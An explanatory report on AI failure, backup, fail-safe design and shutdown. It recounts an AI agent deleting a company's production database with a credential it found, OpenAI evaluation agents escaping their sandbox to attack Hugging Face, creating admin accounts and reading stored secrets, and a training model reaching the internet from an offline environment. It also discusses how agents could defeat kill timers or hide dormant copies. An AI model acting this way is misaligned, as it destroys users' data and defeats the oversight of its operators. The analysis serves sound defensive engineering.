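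When Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it from disaster backups that it keeps at another site. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The two accounts also disagree about the credential. Crane says that every Railway credential had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating credentials didn't make that option obvious. Either way, the credential that PocketOS had left where an agent could find it had far more power than it needed.

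Much of the publicity focused on the agent's written confession, which listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. The record of the command is much better evidence, and both sides agree on what the command was.

### Backups that a deletion can't reach

Grigorev and PocketOS each recovered their data from a copy that they could not see or control. The copies survived because the agents were using their owners' credentials, which gave them no access to the copies either. But neither customer knew that the copy existed, so neither could have planned on it. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted a volume in the same way. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support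 forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

A sound backup has to be out of reach of any credential that can delete the original. One way is to keep it in a separate account where the production system can add new copies but not change or remove old ones.

The storage system blocks any attempt to alter or delete an immutable backup until a set date, even if the request comes with valid credentials. Some products let a senior administrator lift the lock early, so anyone who steals that administrator's password could unlock and delete the backup. An offline backup, such as a tape in a cupboard, has no network connection, so no remote command can reach it.

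| Kind of copy | Can production credentials destroy it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replica that copies every change | Yes, because it copies deletions too | Repeats a mistake within seconds |
| Snapshot in the same account | Usually | Can vanish with the original |
| Delayed deletion | Not until the delay ends, if no command can skip it | Someone has to notice in time |
| Copy in a separate account | No, if that account has its own credentials | A second set of credentials to guard |
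| Immutable copy | No, until the set date | Can keep personal data that the law requires the owner to erase |
| Offline copy | No | Slower to restore and often older |

Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, whether the command comes through its website or directly from software. Previously, the delay applied only to the website, so the agent's command, which was sent directly, took effect at once. But 48 hours is short, because if an agent deletes a volume at 5 pm on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the delay has already ended.

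The delay also doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased the contents of a database but left its volume in place, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply described the two cases as very different scenarios. When a database is emptied this way, the provider still treats its volume as working, and the next routine backup will copy the empty database.

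Old backups matter because damage can go unnoticed for days. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway let customers choose daily backups (kept for 6 days), weekly backups (27 days) and monthly backups (89 days). With only the daily schedule, an organisation that took ten days to notice damaged data would have had no clean copy left.

A model's weights are easier to back up than its users' data, because each release needs only one immutable copy, while user data must be copied repeatedly. However, each extra copy of valuable weights is another that a thief could steal.

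A backup may fail when someone tries to use it. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database every day from the previous night's backup and runs a simple query on it, such as a row count. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the program then switches the database off but keeps it as a spare. The query shows that the backup opens, but a row count would not reveal every kind of damage.

### South Korea's government data centre

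An organisation can make sure that no credential can delete its backups and still lose them if they are in the same building as the original data. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which housed 647 South Korean government systems. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, but all 647 went down.

Only 28 of the 647 systems at the NIRS headquarters in Daejeon (4.3%) had a second server elsewhere that could take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), which cites figures submitted to a member of parliament. None of the 96 destroyed systems had such a server.

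The government first expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. After 12 days it had restored 167 of the 647 systems, or 25.8%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025). w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that by 23 October, almost four weeks after the fire, it had restored 450 systems, or 63% of a total that had risen to 709.

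These systems were slow to return, but the contents of G-Drive, the online storage where officials kept their work files, were lost permanently. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Without a backup, new servers could not restore the files. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, says that some 750,000 officials lost files, though other reports put the number of users at about 191,000.

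### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

Cloud providers divide a region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another. This protects customers from a fire like the one in Daejeon. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain. According to Fortune (2026), AWS confirmed structural damage, power disruption and water damage from firefighting. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so plans that relied on switching zones failed.

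Companies that could move to another region recovered much sooner than the region itself. Kong, which sells software for managing connections between programs, was restoring its Middle East service in a different region by 2 March. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) shows that the company first brought back a read-only control plane, so customers' systems could fetch their existing settings but nobody could change them. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reported that the ride-hailing firm Careem and the delivery firm Talabat were also running again while the app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down. The outlet restored its own website in another region, and its staff replaced missing data by hand from their local computers.

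Policybazaar's UAE business, which sells insurance online, had everything on AWS. Its chief executive said the whole operation stopped for a couple of days. Business Recorder's *India’s Policybazaar UAE unit expects full recovery within 48 hours* (2026) quotes him as saying on 6 March that it was 60 to 70% up and running.

Further strikes followed in March and April, and customers who kept data only in the damaged regions had to wait. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that on 30 April AWS expected the restoration to take several months and told customers to use remote backups for anything they couldn't reach. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from a database company that runs on AWS, said that its customers had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. They could not make new backups either, because the systems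 there no longer responded to changes. Unlike the files on G-Drive, this data may still exist on disks in Bahrain.

These examples come mostly from companies describing their own recoveries, so they can't show how often moving to another region succeeds. They do show that the copy had to exist before the strike, since an organisation can rent new servers during a disaster but can't copy data it has already lost.

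### Why moving elsewhere can fail

Another region can take over from a failed one only if it has enough free machines. Suppose a developer serves a model from three equal regions, each running at 70% of capacity. If one fails, the other two would each have to run at 3 × 70% / 2 = 105% of capacity. To survive the loss, each region would normally have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity, leaving a third of its GPUs idle. Ordinary servers are often available to rent at short notice, but large groups of the newest GPUs may not be, especially when other customers in the failed region are looking for them too.

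Providers also set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type a customer may rent in a region. A customer that has never used a region may have little or no GPU quota there, and may have to ask the provider for more during the emergency.

Some limits come from the design of the network. On 8 March 2023, an automatic security update disconnected tens of thousands of servers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, much as an update disconnected OpenAI's GPU servers in June 2025. Datadog's customers kept sending data while its systems were down, so it needed extra machines to work through the backlog, but it reached its cloud provider's limit on how many machines a group of connected networks could hold. Engineers had to rearrange their use of the network before they could continue, even though the company had money and working credentials and the provider had machines.

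Data residency rules, which require an organisation to keep certain data in a particular country, can rule out the safest location for a backup. If a provider has only one region in that country, the customer can spread its copies only over zones within that region. Two of three zones failed together in the UAE, so a customer in that position could have followed the rules and still lost service. An encrypted backup abroad may solve this if the regulator allows it, but the organisation should ask the regulator before it needs the backup.

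A plan can also leave something out. The insurer from the earlier example might copy its customer records to a second region but forget the search index that its claims assistant uses. It might also find that the vendor doesn't offer the same model there, and could then bring the assistant back with a different model that nobody had tested on its claims. The surest way to find such gaps is to run the service from the second region for a day while the first is still working.

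### What a restore can't undo

A complete restore returns a system to its earlier state, but it does not undo the effects on people who relied on it. While PocketOS had no current data, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping his customers piece together reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the company's records, but any bookings made in the meantime would have been in the old copy that PocketOS was using, so someone had to combine the two. OpenAI's rollback also could not change what people had already done on the sycophantic model's advice.

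Restoring an old copy can create new errors. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant pay small claims. The system fails at 2:50 and engineers restore the copy from 2:30. If the assistant paid 12 claims in those 20 minutes, the bank has a record of the payments but the restored database lists the claims as unpaid. The assistant may then pay them again. The insurer can avoid this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects duplicates, and by keeping a log of the assistant's actions outside the database. Staff can also use the log to find which emails, orders and payments they need to correct. They can ask for a refund or send an apology, but these are new actions that depend on someone else's cooperation.

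Disclosed data is even harder to deal with. If an agent publishes a password, engineers can change it, though they must also find out whether anyone used it before they changed it. They can't do the same for a medical record or a private conversation. They can take the page down and ask recipients to delete their copies, but they can't confirm that everyone did.

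## When should a failing system stop, and when should it keep running?

Stopping a failing system early can prevent harm that restoring a backup can't undo, such as sending a medical record to a stranger. But stopping can also do harm. In San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis stopped in the road and delayed an ambulance. Engineers have to decide beforehand what a system should do when part of it fails, because during the failure they may not have time to decide or a working connection to the system.

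### Five ways to fail

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a separate program, the safety filter, checks every answer before it goes out. One afternoon the filter stops responding while the model is still working. What happens next depends on which design the company chose:

| Design | General rule | With the filter down | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Deny when in doubt | The service blocks every answer | Users lose harmless answers too |
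| Fail-open | Allow when in doubt | The service sends answers unchecked | Harmful answers get through |
| Fail-operational | Continue on backups | A second filter on other machines takes over | It costs more, and a bug in both filters can stop both |
| Graceful degradation | Continue with less | A simple word filter takes over, and the chatbot loses its tools | Users get a worse service, and the simple filter misses more |

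The fifth term, fail-safe, describes a goal that any of these designs might meet. A system is fail-safe if its designers have made sure that a failure leaves it in the least harmful state available. For an ordinary chatbot with no backup filter, that probably means blocking answers. But if people in a mental-health crisis use it, a blank screen could itself be dangerous, and a fixed message with a helpline number would be better.

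Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a fail-open design in its Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, and the user's program receives unfiltered text with the usual success code. The response also includes an error message that the contents are not filtered, and Microsoft advises deployers to check for it. The insurer from the earlier example could make its own assistant fail-closed by discarding any answer that carries this error. If its program checked only the success code, staff would see unfiltered answers without anyone knowing.

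A fallback also has to detect the failure. In October 2025, the fallback for AWS's support site missed a failure because the broken system behind the site kept responding. A safety filter could likewise break by promptly approving everything, and none of the designs in the table would react.

### The safe state depends on the use

When a chatbot stops responding, most users can wait or look elsewhere. A moving car can't simply switch off, and it can't always wait for remote help. At 70 mph it travels about 31 metres every second. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that a delay in connecting to remote staff is a big issue at that speed, because the car has only fractions of a second to respond. It therefore needs a local fallback, meaning enough software on board to slow down and reach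 a safe place without a network.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to rank emergency patients by urgency. Patients will keep arriving if the model stops, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a printed protocol that nurses apply by hand. The screen should go blank or show a clear warning when the model stops. If it kept displaying the last ranking, a patient who came in ten minutes later with a heart attack would not be on it. The protocol only helps if the nurses still practise it, and they may stop once the model has worked well for a year.

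### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had cars all over the city. They drive themselves but can send a question to a remote worker when their software can't resolve a situation.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. Waymo added these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already jammed.

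During the worst of the outage, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so this isn't the number of cars that stalled, although the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that first responders did so at least twice. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

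KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote workers for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that about 70 were on duty at any given time, which would mean a much larger staff. Even then, each worker on duty covered about 43 cars. This can be enough on a normal day, when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If each check takes a minute and 210 cars request one at the same moment, the last 70 cars stand still for three minutes.

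The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law passed before the power cut requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, but that requirement did not take effect until July 2026.

At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and had the cars pull over and park before returning them to depots in waves. It resumed service the next day in most of the city.

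Experts disagree about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human involvement would make them safer. He blames regulators for requiring the connection.

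The right remedy depends on why the cars were waiting. CBS News reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo blames the number of confirmation requests. More staff would shorten a queue of requests but couldn't help a car with no signal. Letting cars cross junctions without confirmation when the traffic lights are out would help in both cases. Waymo chose this approach, with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

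Neither remedy addresses how stopped cars affect one another. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Stopping whenever the software can't determine how to proceed may be reasonable for one car but still be a bad rule for a fleet. Outsiders also can't easily measure the harm, because Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

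The cars have since made errors both by stopping and by failing to stop. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock on 4 July. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another pause in November, when cars stopped on flooded streets. But in May Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, and in November California banned its cars from freeways after incidents that included a car driving through a construction site without braking. Nothing suggests that the December update caused these errors, but a company that makes its cars less likely to stop has to check that they still stop when they should.

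### Permission that expires

A system that has lost contact with its operators needs some rule for when to stop. One option is to give each workload permission to run for *L* minutes, after which it stops unless the control plane has renewed the permission. Operators can then stop a harmful workload by withholding the renewal, even if they can't reach the machine.

A broken control plane can't renew any workload's permission to run. Suppose it fails for 2 hours and 37 minutes, the length of the database fault behind the AWS outage of October 2025. If *L*, the time a permission lasts, is 30 minutes, every healthy workload stops within half an hour. If *L* is 4 hours, the healthy workloads can all keep running, but a harmful one whose permission was renewed just before the failure could run unattended for 4 hours.

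Whether a workload survives an outage also depends on how often it renews its permission. A workload that renews every *r* minutes always has at least *L* − *r* minutes left, so it survives any outage shorter than that. If *L* is 240 minutes, workloads need to renew at least every 83 minutes to survive a 157-minute outage. If they renewed only when their permission ran out, they could have anywhere from zero to 240 minutes left when the outage began, and about 157 / 240 = 65% of them would stop.

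| Length of permission | Healthy workloads that stop | Longest unattended run of a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | All | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours, renewed every 10 minutes | None | 4 hours |
| 4 hours, renewed only at expiry | About 65% | 4 hours |

The best permission length depends on how often each kind of trouble occurs. Suppose an outage of this size happens once a year, stopping everything costs $200,000, and a harmful workload that operators can't reach does $1 million of damage an hour. Lengthening the permission from 30 minutes to 4 hours saves $200,000 a year, but can prolong each harmful incident by as much as 3.5 hours, adding $3.5 million of damage. The longer permission is cheaper if such incidents happen less often than about once every 17 years. Nobody has good data on that rate, so an operator has to choose *L* partly by judgement.

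The length of the outage is uncertain too. AWS needed 5 hours and 40 minutes from the start of its outage to renew every server's lease. AWS's own leases don't stop a server when they lapse, but if permissions had depended on the same system, even a 4-hour limit would have stopped everything. Healthy workloads that stop together would also have to be restarted gradually.

Expiring permissions also have to be enforced by something the workload can't change. An AI agent with full control of its server could reset the clock or delete the program that checks it, so the timer should run somewhere else, for example in the BMC or in the software that divides the physical machine among customers. Someone also has to decide what must be true of a system before its permission is renewed. If a script renews every permission automatically, a renewal shows only that the control plane is working, and a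 harmful model will get one as easily as a healthy model.

Expiry can switch off some functions sooner than others. An assistant could lose its ability to send payments after 30 minutes without contact but keep answering questions for 4 hours.

### When to act on an alarm

Operators who still have control face a different problem, because most alarms are uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *c* the loss caused by a needless stop, and *h* the harm a justified stop prevents, minus the loss that stop itself causes.

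If the operator stops the system, the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *h*. Stopping is better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If a needless stop costs $200,000 and a justified one prevents $10 million of harm, the operator should stop the system whenever the probability that the alarm is genuine exceeds 0.2 / 10.2, or about 2%, even if the alarm is probably false. At that threshold there are 50 false alarms for each genuine one, and the 50 needless stops cost $10 million, as much as the harm the one justified stop prevents.

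Even a good detector can raise alarms for which *p* is below that threshold. Suppose one check in 10,000 happens during real harmful behaviour, and the detector catches 90% of these cases but wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others. A million checks would produce 90 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so *p* is only 0.9%. If a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, also raises an alarm, *p* rises to about 45%. A quick second check can therefore be more useful than a long debate about the first alarm. But detectors trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds much less.

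Using these figures requires knowing how often harmful behaviour occurs, and nobody knows that for a new model. If engineers can only place *p* between 0.5% and 10%, they can't use the rule to decide whether to stop the system, because the threshold falls inside that range. They might then look for a cheaper stop. Suspending the model's access to tools might cost $10,000 rather than $200,000. If it prevented the same harm, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, which is below the whole range.

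The rule can also give the wrong answer when the operator counts only some of the harm. If the operator expects to pay $300,000 of the $10 million and outsiders bear the rest, its threshold is 200,000 / 500,000, or 40%. It would ignore an alarm with a 30% chance of being genuine, although stopping would be far better for everyone overall. Stopping can also harm outsiders. A taxi stopped at a junction may lose its company a few fares but delay a patient in the ambulance behind it by 40 minutes. Ignoring outsiders can therefore make an operator stop too rarely or too often, depending on whether they are harmed by the system running or by it stopping.

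Alarm fatigue is harder to include in the formula, which treats each alarm as independent of earlier ones. At a 2% threshold, staff could see dozens of needless stops before a real one. They may start dismissing alarms without looking, or raise the detector's settings until it rarely triggers, so that the 2% rule is no longer followed in practice. An operator can count this as part of *c*, since every needless stop makes the next warning a little less effective, but I know of no reliable way to estimate how much to add.

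### Automatic or human-confirmed stopping

Speed is the strongest argument for letting software stop a system without asking anyone. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to review an alarm. People are also hardest to reach when many systems fail together, as the dispatcher found when waiting on hold with Waymo.

The strongest argument for requiring a person to confirm a stop is that software can repeat one mistake everywhere at once, as AWS's health checks did when they misjudged healthy load balancers. An attacker who learned what triggers an automatic stop could also use it to shut down a service. A person may notice that the alarm makes no sense, or know that a hospital is relying on the system that night.

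The earlier figures show how long it is worth waiting for that person. Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being genuine, and the $10 million of harm would build up evenly over 100 minutes, or $100,000 a minute. An automatic stop costs an average of 90% × $200,000 = $180,000. Waiting costs an average of 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 a minute, so a person who always judges correctly is better than an automatic stop if they decide within 18 minutes. A five-minute review would cost $50,000, and a 53-minute wait $530,000. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the worthwhile wait is shorter.

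Operators can have software immediately suspend whatever is easy to restore, such as an agent's access to payments, and leave a person to decide whether to shut down the whole service. They can also limit how much an automatic response may switch off. After its outage, AWS said it would cap the capacity a single load balancer can lose when failed health checks trigger a move between zones.

Any confirmation step also needs a rule for when nobody replies. Waymo's cars waited for a reply, which kept some of them in the middle of junctions. An agent that has asked to delete a database should wait by default. If an alarm indicates that a model may be doing serious harm, the operator could give a reviewer ten minutes to cancel the stop before the software carries it out.

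## How is a misbehaving AI system shut down, and how long has it taken?

A shutdown command, whether from a person or a timer, has no effect until it reaches the machines running the model. The model may be answering customers from several regions, and agents running on it may have started other programs. Whoever carries out the shutdown has to choose how much to switch off and then find all of it.

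### What an operator can switch off

An operator can stop a hosted AI system at any of eight levels, from interrupting a single answer to cutting power to a building. Stops near the top of the table affect few bystanders but leave most of the system running.

| Level | What stops | What continues | Who else is affected | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One answer or action in progress | The session, and the effects of anything already done | Nobody | Send the request again |
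| Session | One conversation or task | The user's other sessions, and programs the agent started elsewhere | Nobody | Open a new session |
| Agent's credentials | The agent's access to tools and data | The model itself, and any access through other credentials | Programs that share the credentials | Issue new credentials |
| Customer account | All of one customer's use of the model | Every other customer's use | The customer's staff and users | Reopen the account |
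| Model endpoint | All requests sent to one address | Copies at other addresses, training runs and internal tests | Every customer who uses the address | Reopen the endpoint |
| Workload | One training run, evaluation or group of model copies | Other workloads on the same cluster | Anyone who relies on that workload | Start again from a checkpoint or stored weights |
| Cluster | Everything on one group of servers | Copies in other clusters | Everyone with work on those servers | Restart the servers, then the workloads in stages |
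| Building's power | Every machine in the building | Copies in other buildings, and the weights on disk | Every customer in the building | Restore power, restart in stages and replace parts that fail |

Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft business, covers the first four levels. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the switch can only block credentials its operator knows about. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a credential it had found in an unrelated file, so revoking the credentials it was supposed to use would not have stopped it.

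Closing an endpoint quickly protects the public from harmful answers, but it doesn't stop a model that misbehaves during training or testing, because that work doesn't pass through the address customers use. In those cases the operator has to stop the workload. If nobody can tell which workload is at fault, the operator may have to stop the whole cluster and interrupt everyone else's work too.

Backup power makes it harder to cut the electricity to a site like Google's in London, because someone would have to disable the backups too.

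Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers when an operator or a government should use the most drastic levels. His framework covers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that are easy to reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, he recommends increasingly severe measures that people authorise one at a time. These start with closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, then move to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, and end with shutting down electricity supplies.

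Gruetzemacher accepts that the last step could be catastrophic, because food supplies and life-support equipment also need power. He therefore argues for making society more resilient to such shutdowns beforehand, partly because officials are more likely to order one if they think they can manage the damage. Nobody has used the most severe measures against an AI system, so his framework is untested.

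### Why there is no single button

A large AI system runs on many computers in many places, so no one plug stops it. Its weights may also exist in places where nothing is running, such as backups, and anyone who can reach them and has enough GPUs can start another copy. An operator who wants to stop a model completely therefore needs an inventory, which should include:

- every running copy, with its version, cluster and region;
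- every automatic process that could start another copy;
- the programs and accounts that agents have created, and the credentials they could have read;
- every stored copy of the weights, including checkpoints from training and later models derived from them;
- copies on other companies' machines, such as those of a cloud provider that resells the model.

If the operator shuts down the running copies first, software such as Kubernetes may replace them within seconds. A safer order is to block new launches, then stop the running copies, and then lock the stored weights so that nobody can load them by mistake.

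An operator can estimate how many running copies of a model an inventory has missed by compiling it twice from separate sources. Suppose the deployment records list 120 copies, and a search of network traffic finds 100, of which 96 are also in the records. The search found 96 of the 120 recorded copies, or 80%. If the search also found 80% of all copies, there are 100 / 0.8 = 125 in total. The two lists together contain 120 + 100 − 96 = 124, so about one copy is probably missing from both.

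Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The method assumes that a copy missing from one list is no more likely than any other copy to be missing from the second. A copy that hardly anyone uses might be missing from both lists, and the estimate would then be too low. The method would be of little use against a model that was trying to hide. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once its operators relaxed their precautions.

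Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can list every copy. The developer can stop its own copies but cannot reach those on other people's machines.

### OpenAI's response in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with an unusually detailed record of how it tried to stop the models.

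| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and judged that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Responders took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
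| 20 July | OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting again, cut network access and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 23 July | By this date, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI ended training and inference for the main model and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which they had overlooked |

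OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The account of the shutdown, from 19 July onwards, therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

### Detecting, deciding and executing

The time from a model's first harmful act until it is fully stopped has three parts: noticing the problem, deciding to act, and carrying out the decision. OpenAI lost time in all three.

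The alert that led to the shutdown came eight days after OpenAI's agents first breached Hugging Face on 11 July. During those eight days, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, not knowing that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had software that could have detected the problem much sooner. Its chain-of-thought monitors check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misconduct. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors were not running on the evaluations involved.

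Staff detected suspicious activity at least once before the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced the activity to the evaluation, but they let it continue for another week, until the agents' heavy use of an internal service crashed it late on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month before that alert. The leaders who handled the crash in July did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

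Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, removed the agents' credentials and repaired the weakness they had used. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July with the same models attempting the same tasks, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. Gruetzemacher's framework separates containing a system from removing the threat it poses, because lifting the containment too early restores the earlier conditions. His warning concerns far larger disasters, but it fits this restart well.

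On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Part of that time was spent finding the source of the activity, since the alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts and OpenAI only later linked it to the evaluation. During those hours, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Axios reports that they could also read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and similar credentials.

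Stopping everything took another ten days. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six programs and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They fully blocked new runs of the evaluation that day and reported the whole model family shut down on 23 July. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report what was left to stop on 25 July, but it may have been the models derived from the main one.

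The checkpoint that staff found on 29 July was receiving little traffic, which probably made it easy to miss. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from it. The last copies were probably less dangerous than the first, because responders had by then removed the evaluation and most of the network access. Still, OpenAI took six days to discover that its list was incomplete, even though it was investigating its own models on its own machines.

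OpenAI was more careful about restarting this time. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the keys that protect them. Each workload had to qualify before it could resume. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with another model trained for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after seeing new kinds of failure, built tests and monitoring for them, and only then restored limited access.

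### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI changed how it handles alerts that may be false. It now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

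Under the new rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, rather than a reason to stop it. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, if the alert counted as severe. But staff did not yet know which evaluation was responsible, so they would not have known what to pause.

OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. On 2 September, the company told two members of the US Congress that its engineers were still building the automated shutdown capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is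 building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It didn't give them the logs from July.

Pausing an AI system over an unresolved alarm is easier to justify in research than in a public service. A research team may lose only a day's work to a false alarm, since the run can continue from a checkpoint, so the threshold for stopping is lower than for a hospital's patient-ranking system.

A shutdown that took thirty minutes would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which developed over days, but far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

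### What has happened since August

The new system had to handle a real incident on 20 September, when a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The model used an outside chatbot to help with a research question. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that its messages included a question about the capital of France. The incident was much less serious than the one in July, but the shutdown still went wrong.

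The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model's escape, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have paused within about 45 minutes of the escape, but it stopped after roughly 2 hours and 45 minutes.

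Detection took 15 minutes, compared with eight days in July, but stopping the run still took hours. Acknowledging an alert can add to the delay, because colleagues may assume that whoever accepted it is dealing with it. A safer design would keep the countdown running until someone either stops the run or records why the alert is false.

OpenAI then made a much broader stop, pausing training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models. This was its second such slowdown in two months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's security improvements after July had proved insufficient. The company said it would resume once it had confirmed its repairs and tested them against deliberate attacks. It will not continue training the model involved and plans a new run instead.

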